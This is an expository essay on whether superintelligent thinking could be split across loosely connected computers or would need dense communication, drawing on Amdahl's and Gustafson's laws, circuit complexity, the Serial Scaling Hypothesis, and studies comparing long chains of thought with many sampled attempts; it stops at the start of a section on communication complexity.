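# Whether superintelligent thinking can be split across loosely connected computers or needs dense communication between its parts

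## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built one, so nobody can inspect how its parts communicate. Today's large AI models run on many chips that sit close together in data centres and pass results to one another as they work. People who think about the future of AI disagree over how much of this communication a far more capable system would need. They borrow most of their vocabulary from parallel computing, the study of how to divide one job among many processors.

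Some expect superintelligent thinking to be *trivially parallelisable*, meaning it could be split into parts that exchange almost no data until their results are combined. SETI@home worked this way, sending stretches of radio-telescope recordings to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for alien signals. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's introductory tutorial on parallel computing, it had over 1.7 million users in 2018. Others expect superintelligent thinking to need *dense communication*, meaning its parts would have to exchange data so often, or in such large amounts, that slower links would sharply slow the work or worsen the result, and it could not run on a million home computers.

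### The two positions

In the boldest version of the loosely connected view, a system can be superintelligent even if none of its parts is smarter than a human. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, but they allow that it may consist of millions of running instances. They suggest running millions or billions of copies of a system about as intelligent as the median person, with each copy sped up by orders of magnitude, and find it hard to deny that the result would be superintelligent. Because a program's memory can be copied as exactly as its code, making more copies mainly requires more computers.

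*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" of even less capable parts. These are agents (running copies of models that pursue tasks over many steps, usually with tools) with different skills, each short of general intelligence. Its precedent is Eric Drexler's 2019 model of Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligent abilities come from coordinating many narrow services. Theoretical support is thin so far. *Position* (2026) argues for systems of many agents over ever larger single models, but says there is no proof that such systems are better overall.

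Someone can believe that a superintelligence could be made of many copies and still expect those copies to communicate heavily, as Genewein and colleagues do. Their copies could share averaged gradient updates, the numerical corrections through which a model learns, and an artificial chief executive could "talk" to every employee at once. They also grant that a growing collective eventually suffers from coordination friction and communication overhead. A superintelligence made of a million copies that each work alone for a week would confirm the loosely connected view, but one that relied on very fast links between its copies would not.

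The case for dense communication rests on problems that are hard to divide. Suppose a superintelligence differs from lesser systems because it can keep an entire hard problem in mind, so that a discovery in one part immediately changes the work on every other part. If such a system were split into pieces joined by slow links, each piece would have to wait for updates or continue with outdated information, and adding pieces would increase the waiting. On this view, a million human-level copies would resemble a very large and very fast research institute, but would still miss whatever a single larger mind could grasp. The claim is only that the work that would make a system superintelligent can't be divided neatly, even if plenty of other work can.

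A loosely connected superintelligence could run on machines in several countries joined by ordinary internet links, and losing one site would remove only part of its capacity. A densely connected one would need its chips in one building or a few neighbouring ones. How densely the parts must communicate also affects whether "a superintelligence" would be one mind or a population. *Federated Minds* argues that physical limits force very large minds to split into separate agents, in which case keeping the agents' aims aligned becomes a problem inside the system.

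Another question is how quickly extra hardware increases ability. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge, whereas two factories with the same equipment produce twice the goods. More researchers, human or artificial, speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

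### The vocabulary of divided work

A *processing unit* is whatever one chooses to treat as a single part of the system, such as a chip, a server, a data centre, or one running copy of a model. In a chain of restaurants, it could be one cook or one kitchen. The choice matters because it determines which communication counts as passing between units. Conversation between cooks in the same kitchen counts only if each cook is a unit.

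*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A baker has to mix the dough, let it rise, shape it and bake it in that order. Ten bakers therefore can't make one loaf much faster than one baker can, though they can make ten loaves in the same time.

*Bandwidth* is how much data a link carries per second, while *latency* is how long even a tiny message takes to arrive. A lorry full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours, while a telephone call has very little bandwidth and a delay too short to notice. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Parallel Algorithm Design & Performance Analysis* points out that latency differs wildly from the inverse of bandwidth on most real hardware. Engineers can raise bandwidth by laying more cables side by side, but this does not make any single small message arrive earlier.

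Sondak's *Lecture A.5*, from a Harvard computing course, lists the scales at which communication takes place, from inside a single processor core, through the chip, the machine and the data centre, to the internet between data centres. Each step outward usually brings longer delays and less bandwidth.

The *communication-to-computation ratio* is the amount of data a unit must send or receive, divided by the arithmetic it does in the same period. An accountant who spends a week on a client's books and then sends in a one-page summary has a low ratio. One who phones head office after every entry has a high ratio, so a bad phone line would delay her work much more. Lawrence Livermore's tutorial uses the inverse measure, *granularity*, which is coarse when units do a lot of work between exchanges. The exchanges often involve *synchronisation*, when units swap results and bring their copies back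 into agreement. The tutorial notes that this usually leaves at least one unit waiting.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The best-known limit on dividing work comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Amdahl (1967) was responding to claims that the single computer had reached its limits and that progress now required connecting many. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", that this share had hardly changed in ten years, and that the housekeeping appeared to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve the share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate.

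The modern formula generalises the point. Let *p* be the fraction of a job, by running time on one unit, that *N* units can share. The rest, 1 − *p*, has to run on one unit. Then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If *p* = 0.95, the serial part takes 0.05 of the original time however many units are used. With 100 units, the shared part takes 0.95/100, or 0.0095, so the total is 0.0595 and the speedup is about 17. As more units are added, the shared part's time approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/0.05 = 20, so any number of units beyond the first 100 improves the speedup by less than a fifth. The University of Oxford teaches the law with the example of air travel, where a plane a hundred times faster than Concorde would not reduce the fixed overhead of the journey.

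Gustafson (1988) replied in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* with results from Sandia National Laboratories. His group simulated beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

The gap comes from what each calculation holds fixed. Amdahl's formula keeps the job the same size. Gustafson observed that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger job, such as a simulation on a finer grid, and let it run for about as long as before. Loading the program and similar serial chores do not grow with the job, while the shareable part grows roughly in proportion to the number of processors. If *s* is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then:

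scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s

With *s* = 0.05 and 100 units this comes to 95, and it keeps climbing.

| Units | Speedup, fixed job (Amdahl, 5% serial) | Speedup, growing job (Gustafson, 5% serial) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 100,000 | 19.99 | 95,000 |

The 5% means something different in each column, since Amdahl measures it on one unit and Gustafson on the whole machine. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that the long dispute rested on a misunderstanding. The example supports this. Gustafson's job for 100 units would take 0.05 + 0.95 × 100 = 95.05 times as long on one unit. Its serial share by Amdahl's measure is therefore 0.05/95.05, or about 0.05%, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 95.

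Which law applies depends on how the system is used. Amdahl's law limits how much sooner a system can answer one fixed question, while Gustafson's law applies when the system takes on more questions or tries more approaches to the same one. "More capable" could mean either, and people who disagree about superintelligence may simply have different kinds of work in mind.

Neither formula includes the time that units spend communicating. Lecture slides from Oregon State University (2010) add it. If a job takes time *T* on one unit, divides perfectly among *N* units, and needs time *C* for communication, the speedup is about *T* / (*T*/*N* + *C*). If the job takes 1,000 hours and communication takes one hour, the speedup is 91 with a hundred units, 500 with a thousand, and 909 with ten thousand. It can never exceed 1,000, even though none of the work is serial. Communication time is negligible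 only while *N* is far below *T*/*C*. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that communication time doesn't grow as units are added.

### Steps in order and data in motion

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate two obstacles: some steps must happen in order, and some units must exchange a great deal of data. Either can occur without the other. A long calculation on one chip can have a serial depth of trillions of steps and send nothing to any other chip. Conversely, if a hundred librarians each hold the books of certain authors and have to regroup the whole collection by subject, they can all work at once and finish in a single round of swaps, but nearly every book changes hands.

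Evidence that superintelligent thinking needs serial depth therefore does not by itself show that it needs dense communication. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis holds that some problems can be solved only with longer chains of dependent steps. Even if it is correct, a million copies could each follow a long chain alone on their own hardware.

Serial depth becomes a communication problem when a single chain of steps has to be spread over several units, for example because one unit has too little memory. Boston University's *Parallel Concepts* describes a computer with 16 GB of memory and a 64 GB data file. The University of Virginia's *Parallel Performance Analysis* notes that dividing work can reduce the memory each processor needs enough to make an otherwise impossible problem solvable. Similarly, when a model is too large for one chip, each step of its computation has to pass through several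 chips. Even if the messages are small, each step has to wait for them. With one hand-over per step, a chain of a million steps spends ten seconds on hand-overs at ten microseconds each, and nearly fourteen hours at fifty milliseconds each, which is a plausible delay between distant cities.

In other cases the unit is large enough but too slow. Engineers can then divide the arithmetic inside each step among several units, which must pool their partial results before the next step can begin. Suppose a step takes one millisecond on one unit, and ten units can do its arithmetic in a tenth of a millisecond. If pooling takes a hundredth of a millisecond, the chain runs about nine times faster than on one unit. If pooling takes fifty milliseconds, the chain runs about fifty times slower.

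Better hardware can make communication delays matter less or more. Chips with more memory can fit a larger model on one unit, which removes the need to communicate. Faster chips finish their arithmetic sooner, so they spend a larger share of their time waiting for messages. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) found that processing speed is still far from its physical limits, while communication delays have no comparable room to shrink. This gives some reason to expect latency to matter more in future systems, at least where a chain cannot stay on one unit.

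The two obstacles call for different experiments. To measure the need for communication, researchers can slow the links while keeping the units and the total arithmetic the same, then record how much later or worse the result is. To measure the need for serial depth, they can compare one long chain of steps with many short ones that use the same total arithmetic. Both experiments are possible with existing models. For some well-defined problems, mathematicians can also prove how many steps, or how many bits of communication, any method must use.

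### Training, running and combining

An experiment must also specify which of three activities it tests. *Training* adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the units exchange largely corrections to those numbers. *Running one copy* means computing a single model's output, and if the copy occupies several chips, they exchange the intermediate results of that calculation. *Combining many copies* treats each running model as a unit. The copies exchange mostly text and files, though they could in principle also exchange internal states.

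Findings about one activity do not transfer to another. A model whose training required a tightly connected cluster can afterwards run as a million copies in a million places. Scattered machines might train a model with methods that need only rare communication, yet each finished copy might still need a cabinet of chips with very fast links between them. Today's giant training clusters provide evidence about training, but so far none about how a superintelligence would think once trained. The many-copies argument is about combining copies, and provides little evidence about how tightly the chips inside each copy must be connected. It is quite possible that a superintelligence would need dense communication inside each building and hardly any between buildings.

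### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which separate the two positions fairly well. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

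The collective form suits the loosely connected view. The speed form suits those who stress serial depth, and it needs dense communication as soon as the fast mind outgrows one chip. The guide compares the two using the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one. The guide infers that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. That seems right, because one fast worker can do ten workers' tasks in turn, while ten slow workers cannot divide up a single chain of dependent steps. But the inference assumes that a comparable speed intelligence can be built, and a company with enough money can buy a great many ordinary processors but not one that is a million times faster than today's.

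The positions disagree most about quality superintelligence. The case for dense communication is strongest if qualitatively better thinking comes from a larger network whose parts interact closely. Genewein and colleagues see another possible source in groups of agents that, like research institutes, solve problems beyond any single member. They leave open how much a group of copies of the same model would benefit from this, since copies lack the varied expertise that makes human groups useful.

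Bostrom doubts that every effective group counts as a mind. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he accepted "an ensemble of networked computers" as a possible superintelligence but excluded companies and the scientific community. He remarked that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, which is partly a complaint about latency. According to the reading-group guide, firms also tend to move slowly relative to the people in them. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but only because the organisation decided how to respond months earlier. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group.

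According to Bostrom, the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually build the others. If so, a loosely connected collective that could not think the deepest thoughts itself might still design a densely connected machine that could. A finding that such thinking needs dense communication would then limit where the final machine could be located, but would not rule out scattered machines having designed it.

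## Reasoning steps that must wait for earlier steps

Adding more computers can't speed up a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. How well superintelligent thinking can be split across computers therefore depends heavily on how much difficult thinking consists of such chains. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time, memory or processors they need, has a precise version of this question. Some of its answers are proven, and others are conjectures that most people in the field accept.

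### Wide circuits and deep circuits

Theorists usually study the question using a *Boolean circuit*, an idealised machine made of gates. Each gate takes bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the longest path from an input to the output, which is the serial depth of the calculation. Gates on the same level can work at once, so with enough processors the depth determines how long the calculation takes.

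Adding up a million numbers shows how far depth can shrink. One clerk working alone needs 999,999 additions, one after another. Half a million clerks could add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. The total number of additions is the same, and doubling both the list and the number of clerks would add only one round.

Complexity classes group problems by how quickly size and depth must grow with the length of the input, *n*. Growth is *polynomial* if it stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and *polylogarithmic* if it stays below some fixed power of the logarithm of *n*. Polylogarithmic growth is far slower. When *n* is a million, the square of its base-2 logarithm is only about 400. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies three of these classes to AI.

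| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of polynomial size, with majority gates, whose depth stays fixed as *n* grows | Deciding whether most of *n* bits are 1 |
| TC | The same circuits, with depth that may grow polylogarithmically | Deciding whether any route joins two points in a network |
| P | An ordinary computer that takes polynomially many steps, one after another | Predicting the pattern known as Rule 110 |

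TC contains TC0, and P contains TC. Many textbooks use the name NC for TC. Liu and colleagues call a problem *parallel* if it belongs to TC and *inherently serial* if it doesn't.

This way of counting favors parallel machines because it assumes an enormous number of processors and ignores the time they spend communicating. Many processors could quickly solve any problem in TC if messages between them took no time, but this doesn't establish how quickly they could solve it over slow links.

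### Rule 110, Sudoku and P-completeness

Rule 110 is a rule for repeatedly recolouring a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. It becomes black unless all three are black, all three are white, or only the left-hand one is black. Applying the rule is easy, but predicting the colour of one cell a million steps later is much harder.

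Some recipes of this kind have shortcuts. Suppose a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. On an endless row, its colour after 1,024 steps depends only on the two cells that began 1,024 places to its left and right, so you can skip the steps in between. Rule 110 has no known shortcut like this, and there is good reason to doubt that a general one exists. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so a general shortcut would shorten every step-by-step calculation.

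A problem is *P-complete* if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be efficiently translated into a case of it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its diagram and inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order. If any P-complete problem could be solved in polylogarithmic depth, every problem in P would belong to TC. Most theorists believe that TC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues concede that a disproof would invalidate their division of problems into parallel and serial.

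Parallel processors can still greatly speed up a problem that is called "inherently serial." Working out a cell 1,000 rows down takes about a million cell updates, but with a processor for every cell, each row takes a single step, so the whole computation takes a thousand steps instead of a million. The conjecture is only that no realistic number of processors could reduce the thousand steps to a few dozen.

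Liu and colleagues introduce the idea with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, the printed numbers determine many of the blanks, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others that are still empty. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard puzzle, but extra people would speed up only the easy ones.

The Sudoku example is a useful illustration, but it fits the theory less well. Solving Sudoku on ever larger grids is NP-complete, and theorists believe that NP-complete problems lie beyond P. Solvers can divide such a search by guessing. One tries a 3 in a blank cell, another tries a 7, and they don't need to communicate until one of them succeeds. Liu and colleagues accept that for problems beyond P, the total amount of computation matters more than its order. Much difficult thinking may be search of this kind, which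 would suit loosely connected machines.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that for many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time, more parallel computation won't be enough without more sequential steps. They object to the habit of reporting a model's computation as one number, which treats a wide calculation and a deep one as interchangeable.

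They expect four families of problems to be inherently serial: cellular automata such as Rule 110, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequences of decisions, and mathematical questions. The support is strong for interacting bodies, because physicists have shown that ideal billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can simulate any computer. It is weaker for mathematics, where it rests on a resemblance between school word problems and circuits. A word problem is a small network of sums in which some results feed into others, and evaluating arbitrarily large networks of this sort is P-complete. But a typical school problem has only a handful of operations, far too few for the theory to matter in practice.

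### Why one pass of a transformer is shallow

A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, reads text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text simultaneously gather a weighted mixture of information from other positions and then process it. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer input adds work to each layer but does not add layers.

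Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass through such a network can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Under that assumption, a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, and a fixed number of these circuits stacked together still has fixed depth. If TC0 is smaller than P, one pass therefore can't always work out what follows from a long enough list of if-then rules. The result applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may still handle short lists well.

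Transformers became the standard design partly because parallel hardware can train them efficiently on vast amounts of text. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits. This is the *parallelism tradeoff* of the paper's title.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, gets around the limit. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the calculation gets deeper with every token. Liu and colleagues calculate that a model with 96 layers processes a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps during training, one per layer, but needs 3,145,728 sequential steps to write a text of the same length.

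How much a chain of thought helps a transformer depends on the chain's length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can follow any process that moves among a fixed number of states, such as a turnstile or a traffic light. With a polynomial number of steps, and slight changes to the standard design, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues give a construction in which each token records the output of one gate, so a chain of *T* tokens can evaluate a circuit of *T* gates.

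Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task like following a ball under five cups through a long list of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle did well, even with few layers. The content of the chain also matters, since in an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered at once.

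The cups task isn't inherently serial in Liu and colleagues' sense, even though Li and colleagues use the same phrase for it. Workers could merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as the clerks did with their sums, and finish in a logarithmic number of rounds. The experiment shows that the task needs more depth than one pass provides, which is a much weaker requirement than a long chain of steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that adding blank tokens to the input leaves a transformer within TC0, but that also repeating its layers a polylogarithmic number of times lets it solve every problem in TC. So a model could in principle gain a great deal of depth without reasoning one token at a time.

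### Diffusion models, decisions and the limits of the proofs

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that these steps, though they run one after another, add much less depth than their number suggests. If one pass of the underlying network stays within TC0 and the model solves a problem with high probability, then the problem is in TC0, even if the model is allowed infinitely many steps.

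The proof builds on an earlier theorem that the error from taking *T* steps instead of infinitely many shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *d* measures how many independent ways the answer can vary. If *d* stays the same as problems get bigger, a fixed number of steps comes close enough to the result of infinitely many, and a fixed number of shallow passes is still a shallow computation. This seems to hold in practice. Liu and colleagues cite image generators that stop improving at about 300 steps, and a diffusion language model that scores about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network, and it may not cover a model whose answers become more varied as problems grow, for instance because it writes longer texts.

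Their theorem on decisions uses an artificial game. An agent chooses one of two circuits and then picks gates from it. If every gate it picks outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. One circuit is a simple chain of known length. An observer can repeat the choice with chains of different lengths and use the length at which the agent switches circuits to estimate the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in the other circuit. Estimating that depth even roughly is P-complete, so if TC is smaller than P, no parallel decision rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reward.

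Liu and colleagues designed that game so that approximation doesn't help, and they concede that their results generally concern the worst case. A parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, predicting where every molecule of gas in a box will be a second from now may require following each collision, but a short formula gives the pressure on the walls, which is usually what an engineer wants. Liu and colleagues also tried to extend the theory from finished models to training, but failed.

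They do cite some evidence from practice. In one experiment, neural networks were trained to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, so doubling the depth helped more than making the layers 16 times wider. This is a single comparison, and it concerns depth within one small network, which has little to do with links between machines.

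### Many independent attempts and the need for a checker

Experiments with language models can compare parallel and serial computation directly. In the parallel case, researchers run the same model many times on one question, with some randomness, and no attempt has access to the others. A million home computers could make these attempts separately if each had enough memory to hold the model. The researchers then need a way to choose an answer. *Majority voting*, which dates from 2022, takes the most common one. *Best-of-N* selection scores all *N* attempts and keeps the best. If a test can recognise a correct answer, researchers can also keep sampling until an attempt passes.

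When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help on tests including SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software, and CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

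| Task and model | How the answer was chosen | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Software tests | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250) |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | Software tests | 0.02% (1 attempt) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| MATH word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Comparison with the answer key | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| MATH word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Voting or a scoring model | 40.50% (100 attempts) | 41.41% (10,000) |

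With 250 attempts, a weaker model beat the best system of the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt. The two MATH rows are more informative because they concern the same model. Its 10,000 attempts almost always included a correct answer, but more than half the time the usual methods failed to pick it out without the answer key. Adding votes only makes it more certain which answer is most common. If 5% of attempts are right and 30% make the same mistake, the mistake becomes more likely to win as votes are added.

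Repetition also doesn't help when *p* is effectively zero. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from the older Pythia family on CodeContests, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

A checker that sometimes passes wrong answers also limits how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy. Suppose that 10% of a model's programs are correct and pass the tests, while another 5% are faulty and pass anyway. A third of the programs that pass will then be faulty, however many attempts the model makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan documented this pattern in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model, kept those that passed a standard set of tests, and ran them through a much more thorough set. Weaker models had more faulty programs among those that passed the standard tests. Several could not have matched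 a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made.

They also included a penalty for accepting a faulty program. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation, because false passes are most common on the tasks that need many attempts. With a high enough penalty for faulty programs, it was best not to use a weak model at all. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where some solutions reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning. More sampling didn't remove these solutions, and they were more common on harder problem sets.

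Checking is reliable in formal mathematics, since a proof that passes a proof checker is correct. For a new scientific theory or a plan for running a company, the only reliable test may be to try it, and expert judges make mistakes. The argument that loosely connected computers are enough is therefore most convincing where checking is easy and reliable. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's work would be like that, though a system able to write better checkers could increase the share.

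### The same compute in one longer chain

The evidence is mixed on whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for one longer chain of thought or for many separate attempts. Longer chains clearly do better on tasks that require many simple steps without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 models on such a task. At each turn, a model answered directly as many times as the token count of a typical chain of thought allowed, and the majority answer was used. Voting improved results only slightly, leaving them well below those of chain of thought and below even those of a larger model that answered directly.

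Liu and colleagues report two results from other groups that also favour longer chains over majority voting. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, longer chains did better than voting with the same number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, voting levelled off while longer chains kept improving until the model ran out of room for text. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) also finds that sequential refinement, in which each step revises earlier output, has an advantage over parallel voting at matched compute. It tested three families of open models without extra training.

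*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion on mathematics, using three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One way to lengthen a chain is to insert a word such as "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several independent chains gave about 22% more accuracy than one chain lengthened in this way. Models forced to continue sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. *ParaThinker* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the first few tokens of a chain, which can commit a model to a poor approach. Small models trained to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel were 12.3% and 7.5% more accurate than sequential ones.

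These findings conflict less than they seem to. A chain that is long because of training differs from one that a researcher has extended past the point where the model would have stopped. A problem also needs only a limited number of dependent steps, and once a chain is long enough for them, starting a new chain may help more than checking the same one further. That would also explain why, in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), counting only the shortest chains in a batch could beat ordinary majority voting with less computation.

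Comparing at equal token counts slightly favours long chains, because a transformer attends to all earlier tokens, so each new token takes more compute than the last. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems, let alone a superintelligence.

### When one long chain is worth exponentially many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper result for a puzzle about networks. The model receives a jumbled list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination can be reached from the starting point, and the model has to name it.

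In the simplest version, the network is two separate paths, each *L* links long. Mirtaheri and colleagues model a chain of thought as a series of look-ups, each of which reveals the neighbours of one point. Walking along the path always settles the question in *L* − 1 look-ups, which is 99 for paths of 100 links. With (*L* − 2)/2 look-ups or fewer, which is 49 for the same paths, the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half. A vote among a million chains that short would still be right only half the time.

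In a harder version, each junction leads to a short route, a long route and sometimes a dead end. A short chain succeeds only if it guesses right at nearly every junction. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that, for chains below a certain length, the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. In their experiments, small transformers trained to write only the shortest route moved through the puzzle roughly at random. Their chance of success with *d* stages was about 1 in 3 × 4^(*d* − 1), or 1 in 768 for five stages and about 1 in 786,000 for ten. A model trained to explore and backtrack in one long chain solved the five-stage puzzle every time.

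Three larger models, each with about 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. They did little better than chance until their chains reached roughly a thousand tokens, and extra votes helped only after that. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly retrained a small model on its own successful answers. Its success rate on three-stage puzzles rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and its chains grew longer even though no one had asked for longer ones.

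The exponential result depends on the look-up model, and Mirtaheri and colleagues admit that no theory directly supports that model as a description of transformers. Assuming a standard conjecture instead of the model, they also prove the cruder result that no polynomial number of votes among chains of fixed length can solve the general puzzle, because a vote only adds one more majority gate on top of shallow circuits. Their paper isn't quite consistent about longer chains. It reports that one long chain beat several shorter ones at every fixed total of tokens, but also that extra attempts become a better use of tokens once chains are long enough.

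More important for superintelligence, the puzzle belongs to TC, and processors that communicate can solve it quickly. Each point gets its own processor, which starts with a list of that point's neighbours. In every round, each processor collects the lists from all the points on its own list and adds them to it. The distance its list covers doubles each time, so ten rounds cover a path of 1,000 links. Independent short chains fail because they can pass on only a vote. If they could pool the stretches of path they had found, they could join them into a map. The experiment is therefore evidence against combining short attempts by voting, and it shows that communication can sometimes replace a long chain.

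### From serial problems to dense communication

Even if the Serial Scaling Hypothesis is right, many copies of a model could each follow a long chain of reasoning alone. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second would add more than three billion tokens to its chain in a year without needing to send any messages. If a problem is inherently serial, extra processors soon stop helping, however good the links between them. One very fast processor suits such a problem best, and Liu and colleagues accordingly call for faster sequential processors with less overhead from moving data.

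Fast links help most when many units can solve a problem faster than one, but only by repeatedly exchanging what they find, as in the network puzzle. I think people who cite serial reasoning to argue that a superintelligence would be tightly connected often rely on this other kind of problem without distinguishing the two.

The inference holds only if the work that makes a system superintelligent contains long chains of dependent steps that arise in practice and can't be replaced by a good approximation or by repeated attempts with a checker. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern worst cases. Such a chain would also have to be too large or too slow for a single unit, and a chain too large for one chip may still fit in one building.

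Even a divided chain needs dense communication only if its pieces must exchange results often, and Rule 110 shows that they may not need to. Suppose a row of a million cells is split among ten computers. If neighbouring computers swapped the colours of their border cells at every step, a slow link would delay every step. Each computer could instead receive a copy of the 1,000 cells beyond each of its borders. Because influence travels only one cell per step, the computer could then work alone for 1,000 steps, doing about 1% more arithmetic. This P-complete problem would therefore run quite well over ordinary internet links.

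The trick fails if any cell can affect any other at the next step. The case for dense communication therefore depends on how fast and how far influence spreads within superintelligent thought, as well as on how long its chains of reasoning are. If a new idea in one part of the work usually matters only to closely related parts for a while, distant machines can exchange updates occasionally. If it regularly changes what every other part should do next, occasional updates won't be enough. The theory of TC and P can't settle which is true, because it doesn't count the communication along a circuit's wires.

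The evidence on serial depth counts against one version of the loosely connected view, in which a superintelligence consists of many brief, independent attempts followed by a vote. It does not count against a version in which many loosely connected systems each reason for a long time. The proofs should also apply to far more capable systems, since they concern the problems themselves or any network of limited depth. The experiments are a weaker guide to such systems, because a more capable model may find shortcuts that today's models miss, or take on problems with much longer chains of steps.

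## How much data divided work has to move

*Communication complexity*, another branch of theoretical computer science, counts only the bits that pass between units and ignores the computation within each one, whereas circuit theory counts steps. Its main results are firmer than those on serial depth, because theorists have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that some problems units must solve together require a great deal of communication.

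### Two people who each hold half the data

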